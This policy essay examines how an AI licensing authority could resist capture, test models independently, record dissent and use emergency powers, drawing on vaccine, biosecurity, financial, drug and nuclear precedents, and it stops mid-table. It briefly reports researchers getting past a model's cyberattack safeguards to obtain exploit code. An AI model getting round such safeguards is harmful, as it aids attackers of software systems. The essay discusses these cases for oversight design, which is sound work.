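Even good rules on conflicts of interest don't stop the official who appoints a committee from replacing its members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, saying that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or vaccine policy.

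The evidence didn't support his reason. That August, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and her colleagues reported that the share of the committee's members disclosing a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. An official who wants to replace a committee can use concern about conflicts as a pretext, and the risk is greater in AI because almost every qualified person has some past tie to a developer.

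In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for every baby. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 of the new members and put the committee's votes on hold. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law that requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced.

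The ruling was preliminary, came nine months after the dismissals, and didn't return the 17 former members to their seats. Courts can punish an official for choosing an unbalanced committee, but that is a slow way to protect advice that people need now, since an AI authority might license several generations of models in nine months.

A statute can make it harder for an official to take over a committee. If a committee has twelve members with six-year terms, and two terms end each year, an official who waits for vacancies can't replace a majority until the fourth round of appointments. Letting several bodies each choose some of the members would also help. Congress could allow dismissal only for stated misconduct or neglect. The *Slaughter* ruling depended on who uses executive power, so Congress has a better argument for protecting people who only give advice than for protecting commissioners,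 though the question isn't settled.

The EU panel has some of this protection. The Commission can dismiss a member only for breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality, or for no longer meeting the conditions of appointment. But it appointed all 60 members at once for two years, so in mid-2028 it could replace the whole panel without dismissing anyone.

Warner's bill would let the Board fill its own vacancies. The chair would nominate someone from the same group as the departing member, and the other members would vote. This would make it harder for the Secretary to replace critics, but the bill would not stop the Secretary from adding enough new members to outnumber them.

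The bill also gives the Secretary an indirect way to remove members. Every member would need a Top Secret clearance, and the Secretary would decide within 60 days of a member's appointment whether to restrict that person's access to classified information. A member whose access is restricted would have to leave the Board. The bill doesn't list grounds for a restriction or provide an appeal.

### Secrecy and access to the model

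Requiring clearances makes sense because a committee can't judge whether a model would help attackers break into power stations without discussing how they might do it. But the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and many of the country's best AI researchers are foreign nationals. A Top Secret check also often takes more than six months, while Warner's bill would have the Board meet within 120 days of enactment.

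Secrecy can also cause correlated error. Under the bill, the Director of National Intelligence would brief the Board on threats, and the Board could close a meeting if the Secretary decided it involved classified or commercially sensitive information. If a closed briefing were wrong, outside researchers could not correct it.

The EU rules create a similar problem with developers' documents. When the AI Office obtains a document at the panel's request, only the person leading the task and the two contributors may read it. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the people voting for it would have to rely on what those three told them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but the Commission could let more members read the document on a secure computer without letting them copy it.

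Independent testing gives the committee evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Suppose developers' reports omit, deliberately or by mistake, the dangerous abilities of 20 percent of unsafe models. A committee that relies only on those reports will be misled about all of those models. If one member also tests the models directly and finds 60 percent of the omitted abilities, and the other members accept the results, the committee is misled about only 8 percent of unsafe models. A second tester with the same success rate cuts the figure to 3.2 percent if they use a different method and miss things independently, but adds nothing if they use the same method and miss the same things.

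The testers therefore need to choose their own tests and have more access than an ordinary customer, including to versions of the model without its usual safeguards. If the developer chooses the testers, or can stop them from reporting what they find, their mistakes will tend to match the developer's.

The EU has most of the legal tools for this. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can move to its own evaluation when a developer's answers aren't enough. The office has begun with written questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check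 them.

Warner's bill would give the NSA very good access to the model by providing its weights and the software needed to run it. It would also open a secure test site to independent experts, with limits on what they could publish. But the Board that designs the tests would have no right of its own to use the site or see the results, so the Board could keep recommending a test that developers had learned to pass without making their models safer.

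### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the work. The methods might help laboratories spot a dangerous strain early, but they might also help someone make one. Nobody could take the details back once they were public, and the same is true of a model's weights.

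That December the government announced the board's unanimous advice to publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers, the board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to support Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

The board had some sensible reasons to reconsider. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to the ferrets than many people had believed, and board members had received a classified briefing. They had also learned that their preferred compromise was impractical, because the government had no quick, lawful way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

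But the clarifications came from researchers who wanted to publish, and the public couldn't examine the briefing. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He may have been wrong about their motives, but the officials who wanted advice also controlled much of what the advisers heard. Excluding members with financial ties would not have solved that problem.

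Nobody knows for certain which recommendation was right. No known attack has used the papers, but that doesn't prove publishing them was worth the risk. The first recommendation was much easier to correct than the second. It delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months after the announcement.

Unlike the biosecurity board, an AI committee could recommend monitored access while outside testers continued their work, and require a larger majority before it supported publishing the model's weights. The 12–6 vote on Fouchier's paper would have exactly met a two-thirds requirement but failed a three-quarters one.

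## Recording and publishing dissent

The US biosecurity board split 12–6 over publishing Ron Fouchier's flu paper in full. That count doesn't show what worried the members who opposed publication or what evidence would have changed their minds. An authority that records only the count loses this information, even though dissenters have usually worked out their reasons already.

In an AI licensing authority, a commissioner, part of the advisory committee or a member of staff could disagree in writing. A commissioner's dissenting opinion explains a vote against the decision. The public reads it only after the vote is lost, but the commissioner can show colleagues a draft while they are still writing their own reasons. An advisory committee's minority statement, such as the comments that members of the reactor safeguards committee add to its letters, reaches the decision-maker before the decision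 and can still change it. A staff member who files a formal disagreement has no vote but may know the application better than any commissioner. Staff also take the largest risk, because the managers who reject their objections may later write their appraisals.

Written dissent could reduce errors in four ways. It may force the majority to answer an objection it would rather ignore. People outside the authority can learn from it where a decision is weak. A court can use it when reviewing the decision, and the authority can use it to choose which licences to recheck. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

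### Whether a possible dissent restrains the majority

The federal appeals court in Washington hears most cases in randomly chosen panels of three judges. Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, used this to test whether a judge from the other party makes a majority more likely to follow legal doctrine. They examined about 170 decisions from 1991 to 1995 that applied the *Chevron* doctrine. The doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge who disliked the agency's policy could avoid this requirement by finding the statute unambiguous.

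Cross and Tiller treated judges appointed by Republican presidents as conservative and those appointed by Democrats as liberal. They then looked at cases where following the doctrine would lead to a result that the panel's majority probably disliked. Panels of three judges from one party followed the doctrine in 7 of 21 such cases, or 33 percent. Panels with one judge from the other party followed it in 47 of 76, or 62 percent.

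Cross and Tiller think it more likely that a colleague with different views makes the majority notice that it has talked itself into a convenient reading of the law. They doubt the more obvious explanation, that the majority feared a dissent would lead a higher court to reverse it. The Supreme Court could review only a small share of these cases, and it leaned conservative at the time, so Republican judges had little reason to fear reversal when they ruled against a liberal policy.

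Twenty-one cases is a small sample, and when Cross and Tiller controlled for other differences between the panels, the effect of a mixed panel was only marginally significant. Their study also can't separate the effect of the right to dissent from the effect of having a different kind of colleague on the panel. Pauline Kim later rejected their explanation and argued that judges take account of the views of the rest of their court. Linkous and Tiller replied in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that she had overlooked how legal doctrine constrains a majority.

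On either explanation, the minority judge could point to a fairly clear rule. A dissenting commissioner could do the same if the authority's published standard required it to refuse any model if outside testers had broken its safeguards. If the standard only required a model to be "acceptably safe," the majority could disagree with the dissenter without breaking any rule. Even a strong written objection may not be enough when one official makes the final decision, as the FDA's reviewers found with eteplirsen.

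### What outsiders learn from a minority vote

Many central banks publish how their committees voted, and the next decision on interest rates usually follows within weeks. Researchers can therefore test whether a minority vote contains information that outsiders lack. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that votes on the Bank of England's committee helped predict its later rate changes, even after accounting for financial markets' expectations.

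Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, applied her method to five countries. It measures disagreement as the average rate that members voted for minus the rate that the committee chose:

skew = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n* − *r*.

If a committee of nine keeps the rate at 5 percent and two members vote for 5.25 percent, the skew is 2 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.06 percentage points. In all five countries, a positive skew made a rise more likely at the next meeting, and a negative one made a cut more likely.

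The table shows how common split votes were. The last column covers meetings at which the committee kept the rate unchanged but at least a quarter of its members wanted to move it. It gives the share of those meetings that were followed by the move those members wanted.

| Country | Meetings with a split vote | Next move matched the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 46% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 67% |
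| Poland | 46% | 64% |
| Sweden | 19% | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 54% |

A single dissenter was a less reliable guide than a larger minority.

A dissent can help predict a committee's next decision without showing that the dissenter was right about the economy. Central banks tend to move in small steps, so a member who votes for an interest rate rise a month early may only be slightly ahead of colleagues who were about to agree. The advance notice is still useful in licensing, because a developer that gets its licence by three votes to two learns that a slightly more capable successor might be refused one, and a hospital deciding whether to use the model learns that the approval was close.

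The votes were informative even without names. Until 2007 the Czech central bank published how the votes split but not who cast them, and its record still helped predict rates. Horváth and colleagues therefore suggest that a bank worried about outside pressure on its members could publish the split alone. In Poland, the votes came out six to twelve weeks after each meeting. They contained information markets didn't have, but markets couldn't use it before the next decision.

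Europe's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, also publishes the reasons for dissent. When members of its committee vote against the majority, it attaches their names and a statement of their objections to its public assessment of the drug. In December 2014 the committee recommended a weight-loss drug, Mysimba, over the opposition of France's regulator, which had doubts about its long-term safety, including its effects on the heart. The agency began reviewing the long-term risk to the heart in 2023. When the review ended in 2025, the drug stayed on sale, but the agency told doctors to reassess patients every year because there was still too little evidence about longer use. The dissenters had found a real gap in the evidence that remained a decade later, though their objection doesn't prove that the approval was wrong.

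### The MetLife dissents in court

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. The council can place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability. On 18 December 2014 it voted 9–1 to place the insurer MetLife under this supervision. Roy Woodall, whom Insurance Journal (2014) described as the only voting member with insurance experience, voted against. Adam Hamm, who represented state insurance regulators and had no vote, also dissented.

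A specialist who dissents alone may be more likely to be right than the nine members in the majority. Suppose each of the nine is right 60 percent of the time and the specialist 95 percent. If all ten judge independently, the nine votes multiply the odds that the majority is right by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and the specialist's vote divides them by 19, so the majority is more likely to be right. But suppose the nine rely on the same staff analysis, and their votes carry only as much information as three independent ones. They then multiply the odds by only about 3.4, and the specialist is more likely to be right. Readers need to know who dissented to make this judgment. The interest-rate studies don't capture this reason for publishing names.

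ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, made a related argument to the Senate in 2015. It wanted the views of the council's own insurance expert to carry more weight when the council judged an insurer. The association had an obvious interest in this change, since the expert had sided with its industry.

MetLife sued, and its opening brief had a section on the dissents. According to MetLife, Woodall had criticised the council for declining to assess risk activity by activity, an approach that could lead to industry-wide rules. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), federal judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the company and gave two grounds for rescinding the designation.

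The council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. It had promised in the guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed distress and considered only its effects. It also never estimated how large the losses would be. It noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one kind of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses," then assumed the losses would be serious enough to damage the economy. The second ground was that the council had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

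A judge could have reached both conclusions from the guidance and the council's own explanation. Woodall's preference for regulating activities wasn't one of the grounds for the ruling. The case therefore shows that a company will use a dissent when it sues, but it is weak evidence that the dissent changed the result. Collyer ruled only on the council's reasoning and procedure, so her decision doesn't establish whether MetLife's distress would have endangered the economy.

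In 2018, the council gave up its attempt to restore the designation. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that no company has been designated since MetLife and that the council's framework has changed with each administration. The 2019 version put activities first, much as Woodall had wanted. The Biden administration reversed it, and a new proposal would largely undo the Biden version. At a March 2026 meeting, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould supported the proposal and said he had once been part of the team assisting MetLife (OCC, 2026). An outvoted argument can later become policy because different people are in office, so its adoption doesn't prove it was correct.

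In AI licensing, dissents would probably reach the courts more often after refusals than after approvals. A developer that is refused a licence has an obvious injury and can afford lawyers, but someone who fears an approved model may struggle to show an American court that the approval harms them in particular. A commissioner who thinks the majority is too cautious would therefore be more likely to have a litigant ready to use the dissent than one who thinks the majority is reckless.

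### Disagreements among staff

The FDA must publish its reviewers' reports within 30 days of approving a new drug, so outsiders can see when its scientists disagreed. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the files on all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one recorded disagreement in 42 of them, or 24 percent. In 12 cases, the dispute was about whether to approve the drug. The others were about matters such as which patients should take it or what warnings it should have.

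Nearly nine in ten of the individual disagreements were between people from different disciplines or involved the agency's leadership. This fits the idea that people with different training make different mistakes, although it may also mean that colleagues in the same field settle their differences before anyone writes them down. The files cover only approved drugs, so they can't show how often a reviewer objected to a refusal.

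Of the 12 drugs whose approval was disputed, the agency approved 11 with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage the risks. The objectors may have won these conditions as a compromise, or the drugs may have needed them anyway.

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewer disagreement identifies drugs that later have safety problems in a follow-up study, *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*. They counted new warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals for the same 174 drugs. The FDA later took such action on 38 percent of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about and 62 percent of the others. The disputed drugs had more often carried the agency's strongest warning from the start, 48 percent against 31 percent.

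Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements prompted early precautions, which left less to do afterwards. If so, dissent may help improve the original decision. The disputed drugs may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how many people took them.

The result counts against using dissent alone to decide what to recheck. A regulator that rechecked only the 42 disputed drugs would have found 16 of the 98 that later needed action and missed the other 82. An AI authority should follow up on dissents, but it would also need to recheck a random sample of licences that nobody opposed.

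The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives staff a more formal route, the differing professional opinion programme. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position can file a written objection. A small panel, usually including someone the employee has proposed, examines it and reports to a senior official, who decides. The employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on several nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer, but it took about fourteen months. If an AI review took 30 days, the developer would have released the model more than a year before such an answer arrived.

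An earlier case took much longer. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, objected to rules that let reactors keep running with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes. The agency eventually asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to examine the dispute. In its 2001 report, the committee rejected some of his claims and found that others deserved more research. Giving the objection to an outside committee worked well, but the agency could have done it years earlier.

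Staff also have to believe that using the programme won't hurt them. In a 2018 internal study at the agency, some employees said they thought they had missed out on good appraisals or promotions because they had raised formal disagreements. These accounts don't prove reprisal, since a poor appraisal can have another cause. But people who expect reprisal will keep quiet whether or not they are right.

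When staff keep objections to themselves, the absence of recorded dissent is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 5 percent of models are unsafe, and staff would have objections to 60 percent of the unsafe ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. If staff file every objection, a model without one has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If they file only half, the chance is 3.7 percent, though the commissioners would see no objection on file in either case.

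### How publication changes the discussion

Experts who want to look competent have a reason to hide disagreement from the public. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank showed this in a 2007 model of committees whose members care about both the decision and their reputations. Well-informed experts tend to reach the same conclusion, so when two of them disagree in public, at least one looks badly informed.

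Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all experts know the right answer and the other half guess, with an even chance of being right. If two experts agree, each has a 60 percent chance of knowing the answer. If they disagree, the chance is 33 percent. Both therefore gain from settling their differences privately and presenting a united front, even if the public would have learned something from the argument.

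Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes an unconventional decision more attractive. A committee needs strong, consistent evidence to justify departing from the usual choice, so a departure makes its members look well informed. Members of an AI authority that normally granted licences could gain a little prestige by refusing one, and if the authority normally refused, approving one might have the same appeal.

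In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the discussions before and after this change and reported in 2008 that members had become less willing to voice disagreement. The Fed already published the committee's votes, so this reluctance came from publishing the debate.

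In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the same change with software that sorts words into topics. They expected publication to affect newer members most, because their reputations were less established. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests that they had prepared more carefully. But when it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part and stayed closer to the views of the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

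Publication therefore seemed to produce both better preparation and more conformity. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics each member raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm of conformity. The measure can't show whether interest-rate decisions improved.

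An AI authority could get most of the benefit by promptly publishing votes and written reasons while keeping the discussion private. Members could then try out a doubtful argument without seeing it in the next day's news. Commissioners should sign their dissents, since readers need to know whose expertise is behind them. Staff could choose between signing publicly and giving their names only to the commissioners and the inspector general.

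### Sincere and assigned critics

A commission whose members always agree may gain less from appointing someone to argue the other side than from including someone who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people told to play devil's advocate. Groups that faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. An assigned critic tended to make people think of further reasons for the view they already held.

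One likely reason is that everyone knows the assigned critic will stop when the exercise ends. Colleagues have to consider that a sincere dissenter may have noticed something. But an assigned critic can still be better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported in 1986 that groups using a structured devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus.

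Sincere disagreement may also help a group use facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus had found that initial disagreement within a group made little difference. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with the information divided among the members. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never chose the best candidate. Those that began with different preferences chose the best candidate more often, even when every member's initial preference was wrong.

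An authority can't order its commissioners to disagree sincerely, but it can at least avoid discouraging disagreement by collecting their written views before they meet. If all five agree, the authority could give an outside team the time and access to look for a flaw in the model. If the team breaks the model's safeguards, the commissioners would have to deal with that evidence whether or not anyone had told the team to be critical.

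### A dissent form for an AI licence

A long dissenting essay can be hard to check later because it may mix predictions with disagreements about values. A short form with five fields would require each dissenter to state a testable claim. In the invented example below, a commission has voted 3–2 to license a hosted model immediately and to let the developer publish its weights on 1 June.

| Field | Example |
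|---|---|
| Claim disputed | Outsiders with $100,000 of computing time cannot remove the safeguards against writing cyberattacks. |
| Evidence | The developer tried one method for two days. An outside team using another method restored about half of the blocked ability in a week. |
| Observation that would settle it | Three independent teams each get $100,000 of computing time and four weeks. The claim is false if any team's version completes more than 40 percent of the authority's standard attack tasks. |
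| Review date | 15 May, before the weights are published |
| Classified annex | The outside team's method and the software flaws that its version of the model exploited |

The first field on the form keeps the dispute narrow, because an objection like "The model is dangerous" is too vague for the majority to answer. A dissenter who accepts every factual claim and objects only that the commission gave too little weight to the harm of a false approval should say so on the form, because no test will settle that disagreement.

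The majority would answer in the same document, saying whether it disputes the evidence or accepts it and still thinks the licence is justified. Both sides could also state how likely they think the observation is. The authority can then score each forecast by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a team passes the 40 percent mark and 0 if none does. Lower scores are better. Suppose the dissenter gives 70 percent and the majority 20 percent. If a team passes the mark, the dissenter scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the majority scores 0.64. One case proves little, but after a few dozen the authority would know whether its dissenters tend to see real problems or raise false alarms.

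The review date depends on the kind of release. A hosted service can go ahead while the tests continue, but the review must come before the developer publishes any weights. The licence in the example should therefore state that permission to publish the weights lapses if a team passes the mark. Without that condition, the majority could acknowledge the result and still allow the release.

The annex lets a dissenter describe a dangerous method without making it public. All the commissioners, any reviewing court and the responsible legislative committee should be able to read the annex. The public version of the dissent should at least state that an annex exists and which claim it concerns. Someone outside the majority, such as the inspector general, should decide what goes into the annex, because the majority could otherwise classify the part of the dissent that most embarrasses them.

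Staff and advisory committee members could use the same form before the vote. Giving any member the right to file one would fill a gap in both the EU scientific panel's rules and Warner's bill. The authority should also have people who took neither side in the original vote run the test on the review date, and publish their result next to the dissent.

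## Setting deadlines and emergency powers

A commissioner can propose a four-week test in a dissent only if the decision can wait four weeks. Anthropic released a new model on 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, US officials decided that they couldn't wait until after the weekend to act, and the model was unavailable worldwide by that night.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defensive work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

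Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and its officials called Anthropic on the Friday. A source close to the company says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

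Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The Commerce Department issued the order, which cut off all foreign customers, on its own authority. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, even for a single foreign customer, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

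Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. As Mayer Brown (2026) explains, he also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not mention Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

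### Whether the order was a mistake

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about such users in a defined set of countries but applied the order to foreigners in general, and that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Officials gave Fox Business a further reason, saying that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns and that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

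Anthropic disputes both points. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the flaws as minor and already known. The later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

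*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration in August. The senators accepted that the security concern may have been real, but they objected that nobody could predict or examine the process, and that customers who fear another sudden shutdown may move to Chinese models. They asked what standard officials apply before acting in an emergency, and how a company can present evidence or appeal.

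The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the order was a mistake. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product for 18 days with little benefit. But Anthropic ran those tests itself. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding would be awkward for Lutnick, but the description of it comes from Anthropic. The government may also have had intelligence it can't publish about foreign interest in the models. The later decision to lift the controls doesn't show that the order was wrong, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then.

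The order's scope is easier to criticise. Amazon's technique defeated Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were using it to find security flaws in their own systems. It also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the models the government wanted fixed.

### What a second judgment could have changed

If Lutnick had needed a commission's approval, five commissioners could have met by telephone on Monday 15 June, because US law lets a majority of a commission shorten the usual week's notice for urgent business. Waiting for their vote would have kept Fable 5 online for three more days. The commissioners would probably have relied on the same Amazon report and official briefing as Lutnick, so they could easily have repeated any error he made. They were more likely to have changed the scope of his decision. If they had exempted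 the American users of Mythos 5 that Monday, those users would have had the model back 11 days sooner.

An advisory committee could have checked the disputed fact by running Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and then trying the same tasks on older models. Anthropic made a similar comparison within hours, so a standing panel with security clearances and computing time might have needed about a week. An opinion on 19 June that agreed with Anthropic would have left little reason to keep Fable 5 offline until the end of the month. One that agreed with the officials would have been much more convincing to the public than anonymous remarks to a television network. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The letter was not a test, but it showed that specialists were willing to respond at short notice.

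A written dissent would have taken perhaps a day and needn't have delayed anything. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI was responsible for assessing models. If one of its testers thought the finding trivial, Lutnick would have had to answer a signed page saying so, and the senators would have had something specific to ask about in August. The dissent might not have changed the order, because Lutnick could have read it and sent the letter anyway.

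### Stopping first and voting later

The delay from commission votes and committee opinions does much less harm if it comes after an emergency stop. Suppose a warning about a hosted model has a 20 percent chance of being right. Each day online does 50 units of harm if the warning is right, and each day offline does 5 units if it is wrong. A commission needs three days to meet and, for simplicity, always decides correctly. Leaving the model online until the vote does an expected 0.2 × 50 × 3, or 30 units of harm. If one officer stops the model at once and the commission votes three days later, the expected harm is 0.8 × 5 × 3, or 12 units. But if nobody resolves the matter for 18 days after the stop, the expected harm is 72 units, more than twice that of leaving the model online until the vote.

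Safety laws commonly let one officer stop a product immediately but require more people and more steps to approve it or ban it permanently. This is because the authority can switch a hosted service back on if the officer was wrong, but it can't undo the damage from an attack.

The US health secretary has a power of this kind over medicines. If a drug presents an imminent hazard to public health, the secretary may suspend its approval at once, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. The secretary can't delegate the decision. Joseph Califano used the power in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors and patients 90 days to change treatment. The FDA withdrew the approval permanently in November 1978.

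When the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over the commission's powers in a plant emergency, the chair must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a complete report afterwards. The other members don't have to ratify the chair's actions. It can also be unclear whether the chair is using the emergency powers. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Gregory Jaczko, then the chair, used them without a formal declaration, and critics asked how a rule about plants the NRC regulates could apply to a foreign plant.

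Neither power has a fixed expiry date. By contrast, a federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can make it last at most 14 days, and can normally extend it once, for good cause, by the same period. Under that limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless somebody gave a reason to continue it.

An AI statute could let one officer suspend a licence by signing a short declaration of the danger and the evidence. The suspension would lapse after five days unless the commission confirmed it, and after another 14 days unless the commission voted again after receiving an opinion from the advisory committee. Revoking the licence permanently would require a hearing. The officer couldn't issue a second order on the same evidence, since repeated five-day orders would otherwise amount to a ban. The statute would also have to name a judge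 to confirm suspensions when the commission lacks a quorum.

Fast ratification also counters the career concerns that push officials towards caution. An officer who must defend the order to four colleagues within five days has some reason to consider the customers who lose access to the model.

An emergency order also can't be narrower than the developer's controls allow. Anthropic shut out Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of suspending their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A licensing authority could go further and require developers to show that they can suspend a single ability, or service to one country or group of customers, so that officers have an alternative to a worldwide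 shutdown.

### Access periods and the pace of new models

Emergency powers matter less if the authority has enough time to find problems before release. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary 30-day review before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, so public release may come later still. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft provided for 90 days. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this path.

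Mark Warner's July bill in the U.S. Senate would require access to a model at least 21 days before release. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A developer can withdraw a hosted service but not published weights. Warner's second bill has a 45-day period. He introduced it with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

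Whether these periods are long depends on how quickly developers replace their models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and three more models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) by 9 June, or about one every 40 days. The table compares each period with that cycle. The last column shows how many models would be under review at any time if five developers each released models at that pace.

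| Period | Days | Share of a 40-day cycle | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | 21 | 53% | 2.6 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 30 | 75% | 3.8 |
| Warner's second bill | 45 | 113% | 5.6 |
| Earlier draft of the order | 90 | 225% | 11.3 |

A 45-day review delays models without reducing their number. If every model waits 45 days, a new one still arrives every 40 days, but each reaches customers 45 days later than it could have. The added delay is shorter if the developer would have spent some of those days on its own final tests. The number of reviews is a harder problem, because an authority with staff for three at a time would fall behind almost immediately. It could give a full review only to models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors. If one in three models qualified, about two full reviews would be under way at once. But someone would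 have to judge which models qualified, and developers would have a reason to describe large improvements as small ones.

### A timetable for one application

The time an authority needs depends on which steps have to wait for others. The hypothetical timetable below is for a new hosted model and overlaps staff tests, outside tests, committee work and dissents wherever possible.

| Step | Must follow | Length in days | Runs on days |
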